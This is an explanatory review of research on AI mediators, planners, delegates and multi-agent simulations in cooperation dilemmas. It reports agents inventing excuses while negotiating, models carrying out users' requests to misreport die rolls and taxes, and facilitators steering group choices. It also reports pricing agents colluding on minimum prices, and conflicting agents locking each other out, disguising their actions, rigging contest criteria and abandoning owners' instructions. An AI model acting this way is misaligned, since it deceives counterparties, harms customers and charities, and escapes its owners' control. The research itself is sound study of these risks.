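An earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), compared AI facilitators with human ones. The AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, for example by asking someone quiet to contribute, while human facilitators did so in 25%. Groups with an AI facilitator shared more facts. But according to Córdova and colleagues, this did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the AI did not differ significantly from participants given the same job.

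Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied groups whose members might want different things, unlike the previous groups, whose members all wanted the right answer. Groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities, and their choices helped determine where $7,200 of real money went. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each held three five-minute discussions in random order, one without AI and two with different AI facilitators.

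The AI did not significantly increase agreement, but it had little room to do so because groups already agreed closely after talking on their own, with a typical score of about 91 out of 100. Participants still preferred having the AI. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but it did not make members' shares of the conversation more equal, which suggests that people's opinion of a facilitator is a poor guide to what it achieves.

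### How a mediator can steer a group

The AI facilitators in the charity experiment also changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one AI facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points less with the other. On a budget of $1,000, that is $55 and $38. The researchers had not told the AI to favour any charity. After reading the transcripts, they suggested that it often repeated unusual proposals, making these look more like serious options.

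Parisi and colleagues did not plan their analysis of steering in advance, so it needs a new test. But it shows a weakness in measuring only agreement. Three people who each give a charity 40% agree as much as three who each give it 30%, so the measure would miss the difference even if the AI caused it.

The owner of an AI mediator could also deliberately steer a group's opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that language models from several families add a slant when they draft or improve texts on contested topics. Its mathematical model shows how this slant can grow as people influence each other. The study also found an anti-abortion slant in an AI feature that explains posts on the social network X, and traced it to one part of the instructions X had written. Such an instruction has a wider effect than a biased human chair in a single meeting because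 it applies to every conversation the AI handles.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the AI steered people's opinions in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who resembled the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. If the AI had caused these shifts by favouring one side, groups that received more one-sided statements should have moved further, but any such difference was not statistically significant.

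This is only weak evidence against steering. The estimate was imprecise, and the test measured which side a statement favoured but not which arguments it left out. Every group in the assembly used the AI, so the experiment can't show whether the groups would have shifted without it.

AI can sometimes change when people reconsider their views without changing how much those views shift overall. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on an issue with an AI before discussing it in a group. Their views moved by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion, compared with 0.24 in the control group. The control group's views then moved more during the discussion, so the overall change was similar in both groups.

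### A planner for a shared pool

An AI planner that decides who gets what has more power than a mediator. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) put such a planner in charge of a shared pool of up to 200 units. In each round, the planner gave units to four players, who kept some and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%.

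If the planner hands out all 200 units and the players return 143, the pool refills and the players keep 57 in total. They can repeat this every round. But a player who receives 50 can keep all of it instead of about 14. If everyone does that, the pool is empty and the game ends.

Simple rules did badly. When everyone received an equal share, free-riders did as well as anyone else, and only 5% of pools lasted all 40 rounds. Another rule gave players shares in proportion to what they had just returned. A player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and could never get back in. The pool lasted in 60% of these games, but never with all four players still taking part.

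The researchers trained virtual players to imitate people, then had the planner practise on them. It learned by trial and error to maximise the total amount the players kept. Forty groups of real people who played with the trained planner kept about 150% more than groups under the best of three fixed rules. The pool lasted in 65% of games, and all four players were still active at the end in just over half of those.

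The planner usually stopped giving to players who returned nothing, but only for one to five rounds. It then offered them a generous share to draw them back in. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller.

Koster and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule they could explain. If the pool contains *R* units, the rule divides a fraction (*R*/200)²² of it equally among the players and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. It divides all of a full pool of 200 units equally, but only 32% of a pool of 190 units and 10% of a pool of 180, so free-riders can't get a full share until the group has rebuilt the pool.

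In a new experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI, and earnings were more equal under the rule. A retrained AI later produced somewhat higher earnings than the rule, but with more inequality. Players preferred the rule and considered it fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the researchers explained how the rule worked but told players only the AI's goal.

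### A planner that rearranges a network

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner that could only make suggestions. Sixteen players formed a network and played 15 rounds for real money. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. After each round, the planner suggested links to add or remove, and players could refuse.

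About 70% of players cooperated at the start. By the last round, the results depended heavily on the planner:

| Planner's suggestions | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random changes | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separate cooperators from free-riders | 11 | 61.2% |
| Chosen by the AI | 13 | 77.7% |

The AI dealt with free-riders in an unusual way, separating them from each other but usually leaving each with a few cooperative neighbours. Free-riding still paid at least as well as cooperating on average, so money alone can't explain why people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform may have played a part. Either motive might weaken if free-riding saved people thousands of dollars instead of a few cents.

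A simple rule based on the AI's suggestions worked about as well in 14 new groups. Cooperation fell when the researchers connected as many players as possible. It also fell when they reproduced the AI's number of links without its approach to free-riders, so the number of links did not explain the AI's success.

### What happens without the AI

None of these experiments was designed to test whether groups that had grown used to AI would keep cooperating after losing it. Some groups in the charity experiment lost their facilitator between rounds because the order was random, but the main results compare types of discussion and don't isolate the effect of that loss. Córdova and colleagues warn that groups that rely on a facilitator could become worse at organising themselves.

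When simple rules replaced the AI in the two planner studies, the groups kept most or all of the benefit. The rules still managed the groups, so they were not left to themselves, but the result suggests that AI may be most useful for finding good rules. Members of a fishery could debate such a rule, vote on it and keep using it without depending on the company that supplied the AI.

*Deep mechanism design* notes that communities often develop their own norms for sharing pastures, fishing grounds and irrigation water. Koster and colleagues' players could not talk, vote or punish each other, so the experiment compared the AI with fixed rules, not with rules the players made themselves. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, by contrast, contributions rose without a planner when people could punish free-riders.

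A group may also reject a planner that would make it richer. McKee and colleagues suggest letting people opt out of dealing with the AI, and ask who should direct and fund such systems. Opting out would be harder than it is in a game if the planner controlled a region's water. Some people resist AI mediators too. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. They had not seen what the AI could do, so experience might change their minds.

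### From strangers to rivals

The citizens' assembly included one question, on Brexit, about which many British people had held firm views for years. Opinions on it did not move at all. This is a reason not to assume that the other results would carry over to entrenched disputes, though one question is too little evidence to conclude that AI mediation fails in them.

People in these experiments mostly spoke for themselves, for an hour or less at a time, and could change their minds without losing a job or an election. A minister negotiating over mackerel fishing has to defend any compromise to fishing crews at home. The minister may also remember how the other states behaved after the last agreement, while strangers in an online study have no shared history.

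The low stakes also gave people little reason to mislead the AI. Tessler and colleagues say participants need to contribute in good faith, which rivals bargaining over a catch quota may not do. If the rivals exaggerate their demands, a mediator that summarises honest opinions well might write a clear and balanced compromise between those exaggerated demands.

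## Experiments in which AI acts for one side

An AI delegate only has to please its owner, unlike a mediator, which has to be acceptable to everyone. It can do this by finding deals that benefit both sides or by taking more from the other side, and delegates have done both in experiments. People also behave sometimes better and sometimes worse when a machine carries out their decisions.

### A market run by delegates

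Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest test so far of the market that Krier imagines. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its own employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their AI delegate to bargain. The delegates then advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on the company's chat system. The employees could not step in or approve anything.

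The company ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. Only one run counted, and the participants didn't know which until the end. In that run, the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Afterwards, 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

The interviews were short, so the delegates had to guess about their owners. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, in a chat about borrowing a colleague's dog for the day, apologised for a slow reply and made up the excuse that it had been busy moving house. This was harmless, but in a serious negotiation an invented fact could mislead the other side or commit the owner to something untrue.

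### What a stronger delegate was worth

In two of the four markets, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person's delegate ran on either Opus or a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, chosen at random. Because the assignment was random, the difference in results should come from the models and not from who owned better things.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic also compared sales of the same item across markets. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. The price averages cover only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's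 advantage if it was also better at spotting good opportunities.

The people who did worse didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all four markets, but not which model had represented them, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

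When both sides have Opus, the two price effects nearly cancel, so much of the advantage is a transfer from one owner to another. Suppose the better model costs $1 more per deal. Each owner gains about $2.50 by upgrading, whatever the other one uses. But if both upgrade, the price hardly moves and each has spent $1 for nothing, which makes upgrading a social dilemma. Upgrading would be worth more to the group if better delegates also found deals that nobody would otherwise have made, but Project Deal shows no sign of this. The all-Opus market that counted produced 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of about 196 across all four markets.

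Krier hopes that good AI delegates will become as cheap and common as phones. If they don't, people with weak delegates may not realize they have reason to complain. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer markets, also found that users of weaker agents lose money to users of stronger ones.

Instructions mattered much less than the model in Project Deal. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) found, by contrast, that when people wrote the instructions themselves, results depended on who had written them. Results also varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) calls skill at instructing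 an AI agent "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. Claude interviewed everyone in Project Deal, which may have reduced the effect of differences in this skill.

### People, language models and a purpose-built trader

Prices can't show whether a market found the best trades, because nobody knows exactly what an item such as a used snowboard is worth to its buyer. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, avoided this problem by using a trading game in which they set the value of every item for each player. Three players each start with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone. The value of the other colours varies by player, from $0.10 to $1.00 a chip, and each player knows only their own values. The players take turns proposing swaps, for nine turns in total,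 and keep any increase in the value of their chips.

Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If the first player trades ten blue chips for ten of the second player's green chips, the first gains $3 and the second gains $4.

Qian and colleagues had 216 people play this game. They then gave the same starting positions to language models and to a statistical program written for the game. The program keeps a list of what the chips might be worth to the other players and removes any values that their decisions rule out. It then proposes the swap with the largest expected gain for itself.

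This program captured 74–80% of the possible gains, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, people captured 59% and OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 62%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42–45% across the different versions of the game.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair but misses some good trades. If a green chip is worth $0.50 to both players, and a blue chip is worth $0.10 to the first and $0.40 to the second, the second player loses $0.10 by trading one green chip for one blue. If the second player gets two blue chips for the green one, both players gain $0.30.

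GPT-4o tended to give more chips than it asked for, sometimes five for one, and it accepted most offers. It made many deals this way, but used up chips that could have earned more in a later trade. The statistical program asked for more than it offered. Other players often refused, but when they accepted, the program could rarely have got a better deal by waiting.

Each kind of player played only against its own kind, so the scores don't show which would win in a mixed market. The statistical program might do worse against people, because some people reject offers that look unfair even when they would gain from them. GPT-4o's generosity could lower its score against a tougher opponent. Both language models date from 2024, so their scores are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

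### When people overrule good advice

In a later experiment, reported in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three rounds of chip trading in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each round. An advisor suggested a move, a coach commented on the player's own idea, and a delegate moved on the player's behalf. Players could decline the help on any turn.

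All three kinds of help used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qian and colleagues had found that this model could not reliably propose valid trades, but it outperformed human traders when Zhu and colleagues used more elaborate prompting. A delegate's quality therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself.

The advisor was the most popular, preferred by 44% of participants compared with 19% for the delegate. But only access to the delegate significantly increased what the group earned. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own proposals in all three conditions, but people with an advisor or coach often changed or ignored them and went back to trading much as they would have alone.

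Delegates also helped players who weren't using AI, whose gains rose by 21.6%. This can be consistent with Project Deal, where stronger delegates did better at other people's expense. Price gaps in Project Deal show how owners divided the gains from a sale, while gains in the chip game also include those from trades that people would have missed. For example, if a delegate finds a swap that creates 10 in value and offers the other player 3, that player gets less than half of the value but still has 3 more than if nobody had thought of the swap.

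The evidence that delegating helped the person who did it was weaker. If most of the benefit goes to others, people may delegate less than would be best for the group, for the same reason that they give too little to a shared fund.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Participants in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025) had an opportunity to lie, unlike the chip traders. They saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60.

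Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple machine to do it. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave the instructions:

| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Directly | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine to imitate | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

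The results were much the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. Writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" is an explicit request for a false report, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The available options may also explain part of the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would look dishonest six times out of seven.

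The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in plain English for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, about as often from the human agent as from the model. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines.

Human agents carried out roughly 5 to 8 of every 20 requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out roughly 12 of every 20 in the tax experiment and 19 of every 20 in the die-roll experiment. The tax went to the Red Cross, so cheating on it took money from a charity.

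These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. In the die-roll experiment, adding reminders about honesty worked well with GPT-4, but the other three models kept cheating in most cases unless the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting. A user who wants the delegate to lie won't add that ban, so the company providing the delegate would have to.

Many agreements depend on employees who refuse to lie for their employers. A fishing company that wants to hide part of its catch needs someone to enter the false figure, and that person may refuse or tell an inspector. An obedient AI system removes this obstacle. But the company's written instructions to the system could give an inspector better evidence than spoken instructions to an employee would.

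### Delegates in a game of collective risk

Earlier work found that much simpler delegates could make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game that resembles countries trying to avoid a climate disaster together. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

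If each of the six players gives 20 in total, each keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. The group should aim for the target, but each player would like the others to pay for it.

Eight of the 12 groups whose members played for themselves reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 whose members chose a ready-made program to play for them and 7 of the 8 whose members adjusted the program themselves. These samples are small enough that two more failures among the 15 groups would have cut their success rate from 87% to 73%.

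Owners could not change their delegates during the game. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that this kept them to their original plan, because they could not give in to temptation or stop contributing when they felt others had let them down.

A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. It tested 115 groups of four with a target of 80 and lowered the risk of losing everything to 50%. At that risk, a player ends up with 20 on average whether the group members contribute equally to reach the target or give nothing.

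When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of those with delegates. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4, success rates did not clearly differ, although groups with delegates contributed more.

The delegates' main problem was hitting the target precisely. Their groups came close on average, but some gave far too much and others too little. A group that ends on 78 fails just like one that ends on 40, while a group that ends on 100 has wasted 20. People playing for themselves can see that the account is short and make up the difference in the last round. A delegate could react to what others gave only by rules its owner had written before the game.

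Groups with delegates also had more unequal earnings. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that this inequality may explain why most participants in such experiments said they would rather play for themselves.

Delegation seemed to help people recover from failure. Terrucha and colleagues had participants play an unannounced second game in the same groups. People whose delegates had failed in the first game reprogrammed the delegates to give much more. Among groups playing for themselves, those that had failed gave less in the second game than those that had succeeded, though only seven of these groups had failed.

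A modern language model could track the account and contribute exactly the amount still missing, which would solve the precision problem. But because it can adapt, it could also stop contributing as soon as the others do. It might then lose the main advantage of the simple programs, which was that they could not deviate from the plan.

### Cars that give way by themselves

Automation can also remove people's reasons to cooperate. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had pairs of people steer small robot cars over the internet. The cars faced each other on a single road, as in the game of chicken. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%, and players earned more if they arrived sooner. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could share the delay by taking turns giving way.

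Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once and left the driver to decide what to do next. Others had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment. Half the pairs could also send two short messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you". The table gives the share of rounds in which pairs were taking turns:

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
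| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave people time to work out who should go first. Automatic steering removed the danger of a head-on crash, so most drivers sped straight at each other and let the cars swerve. The drivers also sent fewer messages.

This didn't cost them money. Suppose a clear run is worth 4, swerving early leaves a driver with 2, and a crash leaves both with 0. Drivers who take turns average 3. If the automatic swerve costs each of them only 0.5, they can both drive straight ahead and get 3.5 without taking turns. In the experiment, pairs with automatic steering earned more than any other group, including pairs who took turns successfully. When pairs could send messages, those with automatic steering averaged about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those without assistance.

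Few pairs took turns in cars with both automatic braking and automatic steering, even though the automatic stop and slow swerve took so long that taking turns would have worked best. Another 15 pairs lost automatic steering halfway through the game. They did not start giving way significantly more often than would be expected if the system had stayed on. They had only five rounds to adjust, so they might have recovered with more time. Even so, this is direct evidence that people may not cooperate straight away after they lose a machine that coordinated for them.

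*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 240 people, compared real robot cars with virtual ones. Drivers of real cars communicated more and were more willing to take turns, but automatic steering outweighed this effect.

### Why delegation helps in one case and harms in another

Setting a delegate's instructions in advance helps when it commits the owner to doing their part. Players in the collective-risk game decided how much to give before anyone could annoy or tempt them. Automatic steering was also set in advance, but it protected drivers from the consequences of not cooperating. In the mackerel talks, a minister could use a delegate to cut the country's catch automatically whenever scientists recommended a lower limit, which would make it harder for the minister to give in to fishing crews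 at home. But if the delegate instead arranged compensation for the crews whenever talks failed, the minister would have less reason to compromise.

The way people give instructions can also affect how fairly they behave. Writing a rule for every situation makes people think about what they would be willing to do in each one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe earlier experiments by de Melo in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them. People also behaved more fairly when they just wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation, so the planning, rather than the machine, may have made the difference.

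Language models make it easy to skip that planning. An owner can say "get me the best price" without deciding whether the delegate may invent a rival buyer. In the die-roll experiment, though, people who instructed a language model in plain English asked for cheating about as often as people who wrote exact rules, and much less often than people who used the dial. But reporting a die roll is simple, and a long negotiation gives a delegate many more ways to deceive that its owner never thought about.

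Cooperation also depends on whether others know they are dealing with a machine and what they expect it to do. Fernández Domingos and colleagues put programs from successful groups into new groups with people, without telling them which players were programs. Only 11 of these 16 groups reached the target, about the same rate as all-human groups. Participants wrongly believed the programs gave less than people did. People who believe this may see little point in contributing alongside a machine, even one that gives its full share.

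A cooperative delegate that is easy to recognise can also be easy to exploit. In the driving experiment, both cars always had the same equipment, and both drivers were told about it. If only one car swerved automatically, the other driver, knowing this, could keep going every time and rely on that car to give way. Qian and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models that make generous offers, since people who recognise them may start to bargain harder.

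Someone whose delegate always gives way therefore has reason to hide this. Openness is more useful to someone whose delegate contributes only if others do, because the others can then see that contributing is worthwhile. Many players in the collective-risk games programmed their delegates to respond to others in some way, but they could not show one another those rules before play began.

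## Simulations with AI agents alone

Researchers can run AI agents through the same cooperation problem hundreds of times, changing one rule at a time, which is hardly possible with people and impossible with states. Simulations also give an early look at a world in which AI delegates deal mostly with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a wide range of such simulations, run on several generations of the company's Claude models.

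Some agents worked well together. In one test, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and found 266. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computing and searched a smaller area. Within that area, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computing. The task was easy to share because one agent missing a flaw didn't spoil the others' work. Agents did worse when they competed for something scarce or depended on each other.

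### Queues and crowded markets

In another of these experiments, agents had to get jobs accepted by a computer system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote small programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

Each agent had a good reason to do this. Suppose ten agents want one place and the system picks a request at random. If each sends one request, each has a 10% chance. An agent that sends 30 while the others send one raises its chance to 77%. If all ten send 30, each again has a 10% chance, but the system has to handle 300 requests instead of ten. People face the same social dilemma when they all phone a busy ticket office, but tiredness limits how many calls each person makes.

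*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay by Rohit Krishnan and a co-author on Strange Loop Canon, describes a similar collapse in a simulated market for services such as repairing a staircase. Agents that read a customer's own description of the job found better matches than a standard form did. But when every customer had an agent, service providers received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and the total benefit fell by 88%. At those rates, providers who once answered 48 of 100 requests would answer only ten of 500, so the extra requests took up time they had once spent replying.

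Letting agents attach prices to their requests recovered most of the loss. This supports the prediction by Shahidi and colleagues that websites will bring back some of the costs AI removes. But each simulated customer's preferences were just six numbers, and the designers chose the cost of answering a message, so the 88% isn't a forecast for any real market.

### Copies that choose alike

Anthropic attributes many of these failures to agents being too similar. Two copies of a model with the same information tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a program the same name. When a group of agents had to build "something impressive", more than half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked and divided up the work.

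Suppose ten drivers choose between two equally good roads. If each tosses a coin, about five take each road. Ten copies of one model may all choose the same road for the same reason and cause a traffic jam. If the copies were trading shares, making the same choice could cause a market crash.

Similarity helps when everyone needs to make the same choice. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that a large group of agents converged on one of two meaningless options without any reward for agreeing. Such convergence would be useful for settling a technical standard, but harmful if the standard were a bad one.

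Being similar isn't enough for agents to solve a social dilemma. Tennenholtz's identical programs also had to check that they matched. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other but still all arrived at the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's earnings.

Agents in real use will vary more than those in simulations, because they will have different owners, instructions and histories, and some will run on different companies' models. But if many firms use the same model, their agents could still make the same mistake at the same time.

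### Sellers that keep prices high

Firms that compete on price face a social dilemma among themselves, although their customers benefit when the firms fail to solve it. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, with the same wholesale cost. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

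Suppose three sellers pay 10 per unit and 30 customers will each buy one unit for up to 16. If all three charge 16, each sells ten units and earns 60. A seller who cuts the price to 15 wins every customer and earns 150. But if the others respond by selling at cost, nobody earns anything from then on. The seller who cut the price gains 90 once but loses 60 in every later round, so the cut doesn't pay if at least two rounds remain. An agent that understands this has a reason to keep prices high even without a formal agreement.

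When the researchers removed the private channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices don't prove it, because sellers who compete fiercely also charge the same price. The evidence that matters is how far the price is above cost, and the published account doesn't include that figure.

Earlier work on much simpler software supports the idea that sellers can collude without talking. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two programs set prices and learn by trial and error. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and couldn't communicate. They typically ended up with profits 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. They also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers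 forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in an unchanging market, so some economists hoped the result would not carry over to real shops. Language models need far less practice because their training data already include discussions of price wars. Finding out how often any of this happens outside a simulation requires studies of real pricing software.

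Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 kinds of group failure in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, and also saw sellers drift towards high prices without an explicit communication channel. In another scenario, agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay a fee to guarantee their place. Two agents could end up speeding each other through while the rest waited. Warnings against collusion and unfairness often failed when nothing in the simulated market enforced them. This suggests that a regulator should watch prices and impose penalties rather than rely on the instructions firms give their agents.

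### Shared fisheries

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether agents can look after a shared resource. It has three versions that use the same mathematics: a lake with fish, a pasture with sheep, and a river that factories pollute. In the first, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes, but the stock collapses if fewer than five tonnes are left.

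If each agent catches 10 tonnes of fish a month, the 50 tonnes left in the lake grow back to 100, so each agent catches 120 tonnes over a year. If each takes 20 tonnes in the first month, the lake is empty and they catch nothing more.

Most of the 15 models failed within the first two months. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus managed this in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6.

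Many of the failures seem to have come from poor reasoning rather than greed. When the models had to choose a catch with no group to consider, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. The models that did best at this also did best in the full simulation. Discussion helped too, since agents who could talk usually agreed on a safe limit. Without discussion, overuse rose by 22%.

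Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. The resource then lasted about four months longer on average. The researchers describe this as a form of moral reasoning in which people ask "what if everybody did that?" But the sentence also told the agents what the sustainable amount was, so part of the gain may have come from the agents no longer having to calculate it.

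This remedy would do little for the mackerel fishery, where governments already know the safe catch. Another GovSim test is more like their problem. In it, a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. In some runs, the others talked the newcomer into taking less, but they had no way to fine it or keep it off the lake.

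### Reasoning models that free-ride

Two studies from 2025 found that models that reason better cooperate less, the opposite of what we would expect if poor reasoning caused the collapses in GovSim, though they used a different game. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado gave each of four players 100 points, which they could keep or put into a fund. The fund doubled and the players shared it equally. If all four give, each ends with 200, but a player who keeps the points while the others give ends with 250.

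GPT-4o gave its points 96% of the time, but OpenAI's o1, which is trained to reason at length before answering, did so only 20% of the time. Prompting GPT-4o to reason through several steps first also made it give much less. When reasoning models played repeatedly in groups with other models, their selfishness spread to the others and lowered the group's earnings.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues let agents choose between a group where members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group where they couldn't. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high, but the o1 reasoning models struggled to cooperate at all. A similar power to punish had increased cooperation among the human players in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

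The two sets of results are compatible. In GovSim, an agent that thinks ahead sees that emptying the lake will hurt it next month, while in a fund that returns half of what each player gives, it sees that keeping its points leaves it with more. A reasoning model may also treat such a game as an exam question, to which the textbook answer is to defect. Its choice is then weak evidence of what it would do for a real owner who cares about fairness, though it may still defect for an owner who asks only for the highest return.

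### Agents with conflicting orders

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program on the same machine, but in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the test 120 times with each model.

All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's work, tried to shut each other out of the machine, and disguised what they were doing. The researchers sorted the endings into four groups:

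- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all of them agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, agents wrote apologies, removed the harmful code and asked a human to step in. The older models rarely considered that another agent might have different orders, so they kept escalating.

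Even the models that made peace often fought first. In some runs, a copy of Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 locked out the others, then restored their access and negotiated. Outside a laboratory, an agent might do damage in those first minutes that it couldn't undo.

A truce also isn't always what the owners want. In several runs, the copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a contest that the fastest version of the program would win. The agent working in the programming language Rust looked for criteria that sounded neutral but were likely to favour Rust. When it won, the other two abandoned their owners' instructions. The agents had settled the dispute peacefully, but one of them had skewed the terms, and no owner had agreed to be bound by the result. If delegates for three states did this in the mackerel talks, two governments might reject the outcome.

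### Whether newer models cooperate better

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence. Its evidence includes a test in which groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game, and every group's game was bad. The older models wrote a lot of code that clashed and never made it into the shared program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

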